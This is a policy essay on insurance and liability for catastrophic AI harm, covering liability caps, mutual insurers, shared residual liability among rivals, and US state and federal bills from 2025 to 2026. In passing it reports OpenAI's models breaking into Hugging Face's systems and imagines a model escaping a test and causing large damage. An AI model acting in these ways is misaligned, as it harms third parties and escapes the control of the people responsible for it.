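Cyber insurance resembles AI insurance more closely, and *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) considers its record discouraging. The business grew after a 2002 California law required companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned their data had been stolen began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits.

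In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cybersecurity insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and then give discounts to customers who adopted them. Insurers renew policies every year, so they could also respond to new threats faster than regulators.

Insurers have mostly not managed to make companies more secure against cyberattacks. Companies don't report many attacks, and attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defenses. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers check customers mainly with questionnaires, which miss a lot. A company can truthfully say that it requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts.

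Most cyber insurers base the premium on a customer's revenue and industry, so a customer that improves its security doesn't get a lower premium. Insurers may also avoid collecting details of an attack because the victims' lawyers could obtain those details. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from AI insurance, since AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks and there is even less data on the harm they cause.

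Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. They describe how California took a step in that direction in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their models' risks and safeguards. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, had focused more on liability.

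Others read the cyber record more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making that second proof of identity standard. Trout points out that insurers priced cyber risk well overall, with claims at only 32.4 percent of premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. But Trout admits that this is little evidence of whether insurers can tell a careful customer from a careless one. The concession matters because an insurer can stay profitable for decades without giving any customer a reason to be careful.

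Trout replies that even if insurers can't work out how much a precaution should lower a premium, they can still refuse to cover anyone who doesn't take it. Trout adds that a premium based only on a company's size can at least discourage the company from doing too much of something dangerous, as a flat tax on vaccines or reactors would.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers test AI systems directly, much as companies hire hackers to test their networks, instead of relying on past claims. Insurers still need to get much better at judging AI risk. In surveys, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported mature controls on autonomous AI agents.

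These surveys concern the many businesses that use AI. An insurer with only five customers, all of them frontier developers, could examine each one much more closely.

### The general limits of regulation by insurance

Schwarcz had raised broader doubts in a 2022 article with Kenneth Abraham, another insurance scholar. Trout draws on it to explain why insurers often do less than one might hope. Inspections and good risk models are expensive. An insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a competitor that didn't pay for the work and can offer a lower premium. Customers may also resent being told what to do, and an insurer that gives safety advice can be sued if the advice turns out badly.

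An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information from coming out after an attack. This makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed, but it also makes it harder to learn how to prevent the next attack.

Abraham and Schwarcz are more optimistic about mutuals and insurers that specialize in one industry. A mutual's customers own it and keep what it saves, and a specialist can develop expertise. Nuclear insurance fits both descriptions, which may be why it has a better record than cyber insurance.

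### Trout's conditions

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout tries to explain such differences. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that helps insurers price and cover AI risk, and discloses this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. The company did not pay for the research, but it has an interest in the growth of AI insurance. In Trout's favor, the paper argues against a broad insurance requirement, even though such a requirement would probably bring these startups the most business.

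Insurers can do the most good where nothing else makes a company careful. A developer whose chatbot invents facts loses customers, so it already has a reason to fix the problem. It has much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against routine pollution seems to have made firms less careful or only slightly more careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

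Even then, insurers have to be willing and able to act. They make more effort for a few large customers than for many small ones, and people in the business told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention. A single insurer is more likely to pay for safety research because it has no competitors who could use the results. Insurers do worse when criminals cause the losses, when technology changes quickly, or when injuries take decades to appear, as they did with asbestos.

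Insurers' effect on safety also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a defendant with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could keep its costs down by keeping everyone's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive because defendants are liable for the harm they cause regardless of industry standards.

The table compares the markets on these points.

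| | Nuclear liability | Cyber | Frontier AI under Trout's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Owners of 95 reactors | Businesses of every kind | A few developers |
| Insurers | One pool | Many competitors | One mutual or pool |
| Main cause of losses | Accidents | Criminals who adapt | Accidents and criminals |
| How insurers check customers | Engineers visit | Mostly questionnaires | Methods still at an early stage |
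| Pace of change | Slow | Fast | Very fast |

In the table, AI resembles nuclear power on every feature that a legislature can arrange, such as the number of insurers, but it resembles cyber insurance on most of the others. This gives some reason to expect AI insurers to try harder than cyber insurers did, but little reason to expect them to understand the risk as well as nuclear engineers understand a reactor.

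### What Trout finds at frontier developers

Trout argues that frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. Trout cites news reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer said "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that the rarer dangers get less attention.

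This evidence is only suggestive, since teams close for many reasons and researchers in most fields want more funding. Trout's explanation, that developers are racing and that rivals can copy one another's safety research, is more persuasive. A single insurer for the whole industry would face neither problem, because it would have no rivals to race and would save money on every customer that the research made safer.

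Developers may also expect the government to rescue them, as Japan rescued Tepco. Trout thinks a rescue requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry it considers too important to lose. AI could plausibly cause such a disaster, and American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as vital to the economy and national security.

The government could help AI developers in ways other than a bailout, such as by providing emergency services, payments to victims, cheap loans or contracts. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on federal emergency crews and money, though Trout's brief look at the case suggests they received little lasting charity. Public anger could also lead the government to punish AI developers instead of helping them. Insurance would reduce the need for a rescue only up to the amount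 it covers, which Trout puts at $20 billion at most.

### How to design an insurance requirement

A badly designed insurance requirement would cover many companies and many kinds of harm, with policies of about $100 million. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters. The largest developers would use captives (insurers that they own), which have no reason to challenge the parent company.

Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, each with at least about $2 billion in coverage against a short list of catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, developers could not use captives (insurers they own), and only financially strong insurers would qualify. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such coverage for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30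 million for a $300 million policy. Probably no one would sell coverage above $500 million.

Trout therefore falls back on a mutual insurer owned by the developers or, failing that, a compulsory pool of insurers. Under this proposal, either one would search systematically for new threats. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well, but they were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the business losses from covid lockdowns.

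This plan would improve on the present situation, but $2 billion of insurance would cover only a small part of a $100 billion disaster. The $300 million safety measure that halves a 1 percent yearly risk would save the insurer an expected $10 million a year, and a discount of that size wouldn't persuade any developer to buy it. Insurance on this scale could get developers to take cheap precautions that they neglect out of haste or overconfidence, but it could not replace most of the incentive that a liability cap removes.

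The insurer could refuse to cover any developer that didn't adopt the measure. An outside insurer with a monopoly might do so, since the developer would bear the cost and couldn't buy coverage elsewhere. A mutual probably wouldn't, because the developers who would have to spend the $300 million would also elect its board. Trout prefers a mutual for its lower premiums and greater interest in safety research, but a pool owned by outsiders might be stricter about expensive precautions.

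### Making rivals pay what a developer can't

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, which would give them a direct reason to care about one another's safety. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on state funds through which insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. Unlike the retrospective premium that reactor owners owe, a developer's share would have no fixed maximum. It would depend on how risky the developer was, judged by factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

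Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage, and four rivals must each pay $20 billion of it. The $300 million safety measure still saves the developer only $100 million a year, so the developer won't buy it alone. But it also saves each rival $100 million a year. If each rival contributed $50 million, the developer would break even and every rival would come out ahead.

Friedman expects rivals to act on this shared interest, perhaps by agreeing on safety standards, paying for outside audits, or sharing tools that detect dangerous behavior in AI systems. They might also form a mutual insurer that offers more coverage to members with better safety practices, as many large American law firms have done despite being competitors. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law.

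An obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would owe nothing until the developer had used up its own money. The developer in the example would lose its $20 billion with or without the scheme, so it would have no less reason to be careful. Friedman adds that victims already bear the damage a judgment-proof firm can't pay for, and they can do little about the firm's behavior. Rivals could do more, and they would press a developer harder to change the more reckless they thought it was.

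The rule is a good answer, but Friedman isn't sure it should always apply. A bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might end up with a less careful company. Friedman therefore considers making rivals pay sooner, perhaps as a loan the developer would have to repay. Any such exception would weaken the rule, because every large developer could argue that it was too valuable to fail.

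Friedman wants safer firms to owe less, but the formula for dividing the bill uses computing power, model size and revenue, which don't measure how careful a firm is. Trout's fee based on computing power has the same flaw.

### Utilities that cooperated and developers that race

The strongest precedent for peer pressure is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members had little reason to compete. When they founded it, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region and charged prices that regulators approved. A utility lost no customers by lending an engineer to a struggling plant or explaining how it had narrowly avoided an accident.

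Frontier developers compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Letting rivals judge their safety might require them to reveal how they train their models. Suppose all five agreed to delay their next models by a month for more testing. A developer that broke the agreement could immediately win customers from the other four, while its share of the added risk might cost it an average of $100 million a year. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he dragged his feet on AI until he realized it would happen with or without him.

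AI developers also benefit when a competitor slows down, whether or not the competitor's model is dangerous. A developer warned by a rival would therefore have good reason to suspect the rival's motives, and a regulator might find it hard to tell whether the warning was sincere. A nuclear utility in Ohio gained nothing when a plant in Pennsylvania closed, so its criticism of the plant was easier to believe.

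The history of the nuclear pool raises another doubt. In 1975 Congress made all reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, which is close to what Friedman proposes. Trout notes that the owners formed an effective body to police one another only after Three Mile Island, and suspects that a bill due only after a disaster is too remote to change behavior. This is a weak test of Friedman's idea, because an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and the accident came only four years later. A possible bill of $20 billion would get more attention. Still, the owners began to cooperate only when an accident threatened the whole industry.

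AI developers may share that kind of risk too, since one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them. They already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout says it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute. A mutual that charged annual premiums might help by making the cost harder to ignore. It could also give developers a more neutral inspector than a rival, as long as the largest members did not control it.

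### Why insurance depends on liability

All these schemes assume that courts will hold developers liable. Friedman acknowledges that rivals have little to fear if the developer that caused the damage rarely owes anything. Weil and Arnold (2025) make the same point about compulsory insurance in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that would use it up. If courts would always hold the developer liable, a fair annual premium is $20 million, and halving the risk cuts the insurer's expected claims by $10 million a year. If courts would hold it liable only one time in ten, the premium is $2 million and halving the risk cuts expected claims by only $1 million, so the insurer has a tenth of the incentive to reduce the same danger.

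Weil's objection to fees set in advance also applies to insurance premiums, and Weil and Arnold accept that insurance may be less valuable because AI risk is hard to measure. But an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has more reason than an official to improve its methods.

Because insurance depends on liability, Weil and Arnold oppose laws that would protect developers from lawsuits in return for publishing information or passing an outside review. Such a law would reduce developers' incentive to take precautions it didn't require. Insurers might also help developers pass the review rather than make their models safer, because that could be a cheaper way to reduce claims.

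## Who would gain from a cap on AI liability

Weil and Arnold's objection to protecting developers from lawsuits also applies to a liability cap. However, a cap would greatly benefit a developer that could pay for a catastrophe, while doing nothing for one that would go bankrupt before reaching the cap.

### A rich developer and a poor one

Suppose two developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and courts would hold them liable for all of it. One could pay in full, while the other has only $5 billion. Congress then caps liability at $20 billion.

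Without the cap, the rich developer expects to pay $1 billion a year in damages. The cap cuts that to $200 million, saving the developer $800 million a year. The poor developer expects to pay $50 million a year with or without the cap, because bankruptcy already limits its payments to $5 billion.

Now suppose Congress also makes both developers buy insurance up to the cap. If the premium equals the expected claims, $20 billion of coverage costs $200 million a year. The rich developer is no worse off, since the premium replaces damages it already expected to pay. The poor developer's costs rise by $150 million a year.

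| Expected yearly cost | No cap | Cap | Cap and compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the rich developer | $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| To those it harms | None | $800 million | $800 million |
| To the poor developer | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| To those it harms | $950 million | $950 million | $800 million |

The rich developer's $800 million is a subsidy from victims, or from taxpayers if the government indemnifies the developer. The poor developer's extra $150 million is a charge for risk that it used to pass on to victims, and it still passes on most of that risk. The cap is the unfair part of this scheme, although a small company will say it is the insurance requirement. Congress could drop the cap and keep the requirement.

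Requiring insurance could still put the poor developer at an unfair disadvantage if insurers charge far more than the expected claims. Insurers told Trout they would want 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for catastrophe cover. At those rates, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year, if anyone sold that much. A rich developer might persuade regulators to accept proof of its assets instead of a policy, but the poor one couldn't, so it would pay at least $1 billion a year more than its rival for an equally dangerous model. The government could prevent this by selling the cover itself at the expected cost of claims.

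The cap also leads the rich developer to drop the $300 million safety measure from the earlier example, which it would otherwise buy. Its total yearly cost falls from $800 million ($300 million for the measure and $500 million in expected damages) to $200 million. Victims' expected uncompensated losses rise from zero to $800 million. The developer therefore gains $600 million while victims lose $800 million, a net loss of $200 million. The poor developer would not have bought the measure even without the cap, so the cap does not change its decision.

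All of these figures assume that courts would hold the developer liable. If courts would do so only one time in ten, the rich developer expects to pay $100 million a year. A law that made it strictly liable but capped its liability at $20 billion would double that expected payment. The law would save the developer money only if courts would otherwise have held it liable more than one time in five.

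No court has heard a case about an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows which side of that line one would fall on. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs three changes before AI companies will answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. If existing law is that weak, Trout's combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap could cost even a rich developer more than it pays now, while a cap without strict liability would weaken the law further.

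### Whether a cap would exceed what developers can pay

In arguing for a cap, Trout assumes that lawmakers would set it "well above the expected solvency of liable parties" (*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). A cap that high would subsidize nobody, because every developer would go bankrupt before reaching it. But Trout also suggests, in the same paragraph, that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. Lawmakers could follow both pieces of advice only if no developer could pay anything close to $200 billion. The two conflict for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which by Trout's count each have hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets.

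Anthropic might have seemed to fit the premise better in 2024. When it went public in November 2026, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $20 billion cap is about 1 percent of that value, and a $200 billion cap is about 11 percent.

Market value overstates what victims could collect, though. Investors pay for shares mainly because they expect large profits in later years, and a court can't seize those profits in advance. To pay victims, the company would have to borrow, sell assets or issue new shares just after its model had done $100 billion of damage. By then its customers might be leaving, and a regulator might have ordered it to withdraw the model. Market value can also change quickly without a disaster. According to *Fortune*, Anthropic's shares fell below the offer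 price within a week of the offering and stood about 45 percent above it on December 4, a difference of more than $600 billion in market value.

Victims would also have to share a bankrupt developer's assets with other creditors. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If a developer with commitments like these went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, and U.S. bankruptcy law generally gives accident victims no priority over them. Suppose suppliers claimed $300 billion, victims claimed $100 billion, and the company had $80 billion left. Victims would receive $20 billion, the same as under the cap.

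That outcome requires an enormous fall in value. A company worth $1.75 trillion that lost 80 percent of its value would still be worth $350 billion, and its investors would probably rather raise $100 billion than lose it. The share offering was worth about $81 billion, and any of that Anthropic keeps as cash would not disappear in a disaster.

A $20 billion cap would almost certainly subsidize the richest developers. A $200 billion cap might too, depending on how badly the disaster damaged the company. Trout's premise now fits smaller developers better than large ones, but only the large ones would gain from a cap.

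Lawmakers could avoid guessing by setting each developer's cap at a fixed sum or at its own net assets, whichever was higher. They could also require $20 billion of insurance without capping liability above it, much as Germany and Switzerland did for reactors. An insurer that sells $20 billion of cover can lose no more than that on damages, however much its customer owes. Trout's worry that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap therefore applies only if the law makes developers insure everything they might owe.

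### How Price-Anderson treats small reactors

The nuclear scheme requires much less of small operators. A power reactor that generates less than 100 megawatts of electricity is not part of the industry pool, so its owner never owes a retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service explains that the owner must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby. Liability is capped at $560 million, and the government pays any damages above the insurance, up to that cap. For a reactor with the minimum insurance, the government could owe up to $555.5 million.

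Universities get even more help under the Price-Anderson Act. According to the U.S. Code, a nonprofit university with a research reactor does not have to buy liability insurance, and the government indemnifies it for damages above $250,000, up to $500 million.

An AI scheme could likewise let small developers and universities buy modest insurance while the government covered the next layer of losses. But small reactors get this treatment partly because they contain less radioactive material and can do less damage, and a company with little money can still train a dangerous model. If the developer with little money in the example got the same relief as a university, other people would still bear $950 million a year of its expected damage.

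Any relief should therefore depend on how much harm a model could do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, makes roughly that distinction in its model legislation. The bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm only on frontier developers, not on startups, university researchers or companies that merely use the models. But a startup that trained a frontier model should count as a frontier developer.

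The rules for small modular reactors, which companies plan to build in groups, show how much an owner's obligations depend on where lawmakers set the threshold. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant would count as a single reactor in the industry pool, so after an accident the owner would owe up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Six 77-megawatt reactors, the design NuScale Power submitted for approval, would not be in the pool. That 462-megawatt plant would need only one insurance policy of up to $74 million, while a single reactor of the same capacity would have to carry $500 million and join the pool. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been studying whether to require more.

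A threshold based on the computing used for each model would have the same problem, because a developer could train several models just below it and have them work together. A threshold that counted all the models a company runs together would be harder to evade, but regulators would have to know about all of them.

New frontier developers may still need help paying for insurance. Government insurance priced at its expected cost, or a loan for the first few premiums, would be better than a lower insurance requirement. Either would remove a barrier for new firms while still making them pay for the risk they create.

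### Whether AI will concentrate anyway

Trout accepts that liability creates barriers to entry but cites research suggesting that AI will produce natural monopolies whatever the liability rule. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a frontier model costs much more than serving each additional customer, so the largest developer can spread that cost over the most customers.

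If that is right, insurance premiums won't determine how many developers survive. In the example, the fair premium of $200 million is about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which *Fortune* put at $17 billion. The premium could matter much more to a new company. An Illinois bill on AI liability that stalled in May 2026 would have counted a model as frontier once its computing cost passed $100 million. A developer just above that threshold would pay about twice as much for a year of insurance as it spent on computing for the model.

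A developer with a less dangerous model should pay a lower premium. But if the model carries a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, a company that can't afford to insure a fifth of that loss probably should not release the model. If the model's public benefits justified an exception, a direct grant to the developer would be better than letting it go uninsured.

The prediction of monopoly also weakens Trout's case for a cap. If only a few enormous companies will train frontier models, they are the most likely to be able to pay for a catastrophe, so a cap would subsidize them the most. Trout dismisses worries about competition because these companies will be so large, which is hard to reconcile with assuming that they will be too poor to pay more than the cap.

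Even if some concentration among AI developers is unavoidable, the degree matters. Five developers can compare their practices, and customers can leave a careless one. If there were only one developer, customers could not leave, and the government would find it much harder to let the company fail. Congress has no reason to give companies that are already ahead an added advantage of $800 million a year.

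### Who asked for a liability shield

The Trump administration has publicly rejected a cap on AI liability. On September 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI companies had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and then asked for a "liability shield." He called that good business for them and bad business for the American people (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the company's models breaking into Hugging Face.

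In the remarks Pringle quotes, Bessent did not name any company that had asked for a liability shield or any document containing such a request. The 10 percent figure matches a warning by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had said the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade was low but could be as high as 10 percent. Days before, Anthropic's cofounder Dario Amodei had published a letter urging developers to slow down and calling for government support in making safety standards binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in an interview. In Pringle's account, neither request included relief from liability.

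The clearest request for a liability shield came from OpenAI. In spring 2026, the company supported Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would have freed frontier developers from most liability for catastrophes, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, has caused some confusion because it uses a threshold similar to the Illinois bill's, but to limit regulators before a disaster rather than what victims can claim afterward. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) reports that the draft still put Anthropic on the defensive, because people had long regarded it as the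 developer most concerned with safety.

Bessent seems to have had two kinds of help in mind. He refused to take liability "off of our hands," as he imagined the companies asking. Doing so would leave victims unpaid, as the Illinois bill would have done. He also refused to say that the government would take responsibility. That kind of help sounds like an indemnity funded by taxpayers. He did not discuss having developers pay the government for an indemnity, so his remarks don't settle whether the administration would accept that arrangement.

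Human extinction was also an odd example for him to choose. Liability can do little about it, since nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. His argument works better for disasters after which victims can still sue and courts can still hear their claims.

A separate dispute concerns antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce it, has warned about companies that jointly ask for regulation and for relief from antitrust law. Senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

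Developers have a legitimate reason to want an antitrust exemption. An agreement among rivals to release models more slowly could break the law even if its only purpose was safety, and Friedman's plan for making rivals share liability might need an exemption too. But an exemption could also help established companies keep out new ones or charge more. Combined with a liability cap, it would let the richest developers coordinate while owing less for any resulting harm. A narrow exemption for sharing incident reports and setting inspection standards would carry less of that risk than one that let developers agree on release dates.

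### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "critical harm," defined as at least $1 billion in property damage or the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a report summarizing its safety tests.

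These conditions were weak. The developer would write its own protocol, and the bill set no minimum standard for what the tests had to find. It required only high-level summaries, which the developer could redact to protect trade secrets. The shield did not depend on following the protocol after release, when most of the harm would happen. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

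The shield would not have required developers to pay a fee or carry insurance, and it would not have created a fund for victims. For the rich developer in the example, it would be worth up to $1 billion a year, $200 million more than the cap, because under the cap the developer would still pay the first $20 billion. The poor developer would save up to $50 million. Under the shield, a developer could owe $900 million for a disaster that did $900 million of damage and nothing for one that did twice as much.

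The bill would also have protected developers where they have the most control. It covered harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harm from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose model escaped from a test and did billions of dollars of damage could have been protected. The developer in the earlier example of the $100 billion cyberattack would probably not have been, because a gang directed the model.

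The bill never reached a floor vote. The Illinois Senate extended its committee deadline three times, from March 27 to May 22, and that day sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead passed Senate Bill 315, which requires the largest developers to report on risks such as help with making weapons, the Daily Herald reported. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

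In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed a narrower shield that would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. NBC News reported that the bill would make professionals responsible for the advice they give and would require transparency from developers. It would not protect developers that acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct. Her bill is easier to defend than the Illinois bill because a doctor can check an AI system's answer before acting on it and usually carries malpractice insurance. Those safeguards don't protect someone whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack.

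### Proposals to make developers pay more

Most of the recent proposals in Congress would widen liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Trahan news release, via Targeted News Service) on October 7, 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer when its AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face is one such third party, because it never chose to use the models that broke into its systems.

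On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse.

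Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, sponsored the AI LEAD Act, mainly to protect children who use chatbots. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims against their makers, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. The bill would make developers and the businesses that deploy their systems liable for harm, and would create a federal right to sue (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*). Its section on "unconscionable" limits on liability could affect contracts like OpenAI's, which caps what the company owes at a year of fees.

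A third approach is a duty of care, which requires developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included one in a March 2026 draft called the Trump America AI Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Her draft would override some state AI laws but let states give people more protection. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that combined a duty of care with federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That bill would also override state AI laws, so whether it widened liability overall would depend on what those laws would otherwise have required.

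A duty of care resembles negligence, so a developer that met it could owe nothing for a catastrophe. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a frontier developer would instead be liable for all the catastrophic harm its model caused, even if the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly. In effect, the bill would impose the most liability for the kind of disaster for which the Illinois bill would have removed liability.

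Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that liability may be one of the best ways to prevent harm. That may be true for the rich developer, but the poor one would still have only $5 billion to lose. Wider liability will therefore affect poorly funded developers only if they are required to carry insurance. Rich developers will ask for a cap in return for accepting strict liability, which gives Congress something to bargain with.

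### What Congress could ask for in return

In return for a cap, the government should first ask the developer for a fee. In the example, capping the rich developer's liability moves $800 million a year of expected damage to someone else, so a fair fee is at least $800 million a year. If the fee falls in proportion to the risk, the developer will buy the $300 million safety measure, just as it would without a cap. The government should also promise to pay victims' losses above the cap, because otherwise it would collect money for a risk that victims still bear.

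The fee can reward safety only if someone checks what developers do. The Illinois bill took a step toward inspection by letting a developer with a similar safety protocol qualify for the shield if it agreed to give a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. But this agreement was optional, and the developer did not have to fix anything the agency found. A better law would require access to models and records, and would suspend the cap for new models until the developer corrected serious problems. The risk of losing the cap would give developers a reason to correct them even without a license to lose.

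Developers should also report incidents and near misses, because insurers and officials can't price a risk they know nothing about. Companies usually resist this, since their reports can help people who sue them. A cap makes disclosure less dangerous, so Congress could reasonably demand it in exchange. The reports should go to a body that shares them with insurers, rivals and outside researchers after removing details that would help attackers. After the Hugging Face break-in, the victim had to ask OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done, which this reporting requirement would have obliged OpenAI to provide.

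An expiry date would force Congress to review the arrangement, although the nuclear example is not encouraging. Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act five times, and existing reactors would keep its protection even if it expired. An expiry date could have more effect on AI because developers replace their models quickly. If protection ended after five years for every model still in use, a developer would soon have no models covered under the old terms. Without that limit, developers could keep old models running to preserve their protection, as reactor owners can.

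The cap should also rise. The nuclear cap stayed at $560 million for nearly two decades after 1957 while the industry grew, and AI companies can outgrow a fixed cap much faster. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. A $20 billion cap would have equaled more than three years of its revenue at the earlier rate but less than four months at the later one. Congress could tie each developer's cap to its revenue or net assets, with a minimum that rises with inflation and the amount of insurance available. The cap should not fall when a developer leaves the market, as the nuclear cap does when a reactor closes, because the remaining models would be no less dangerous.
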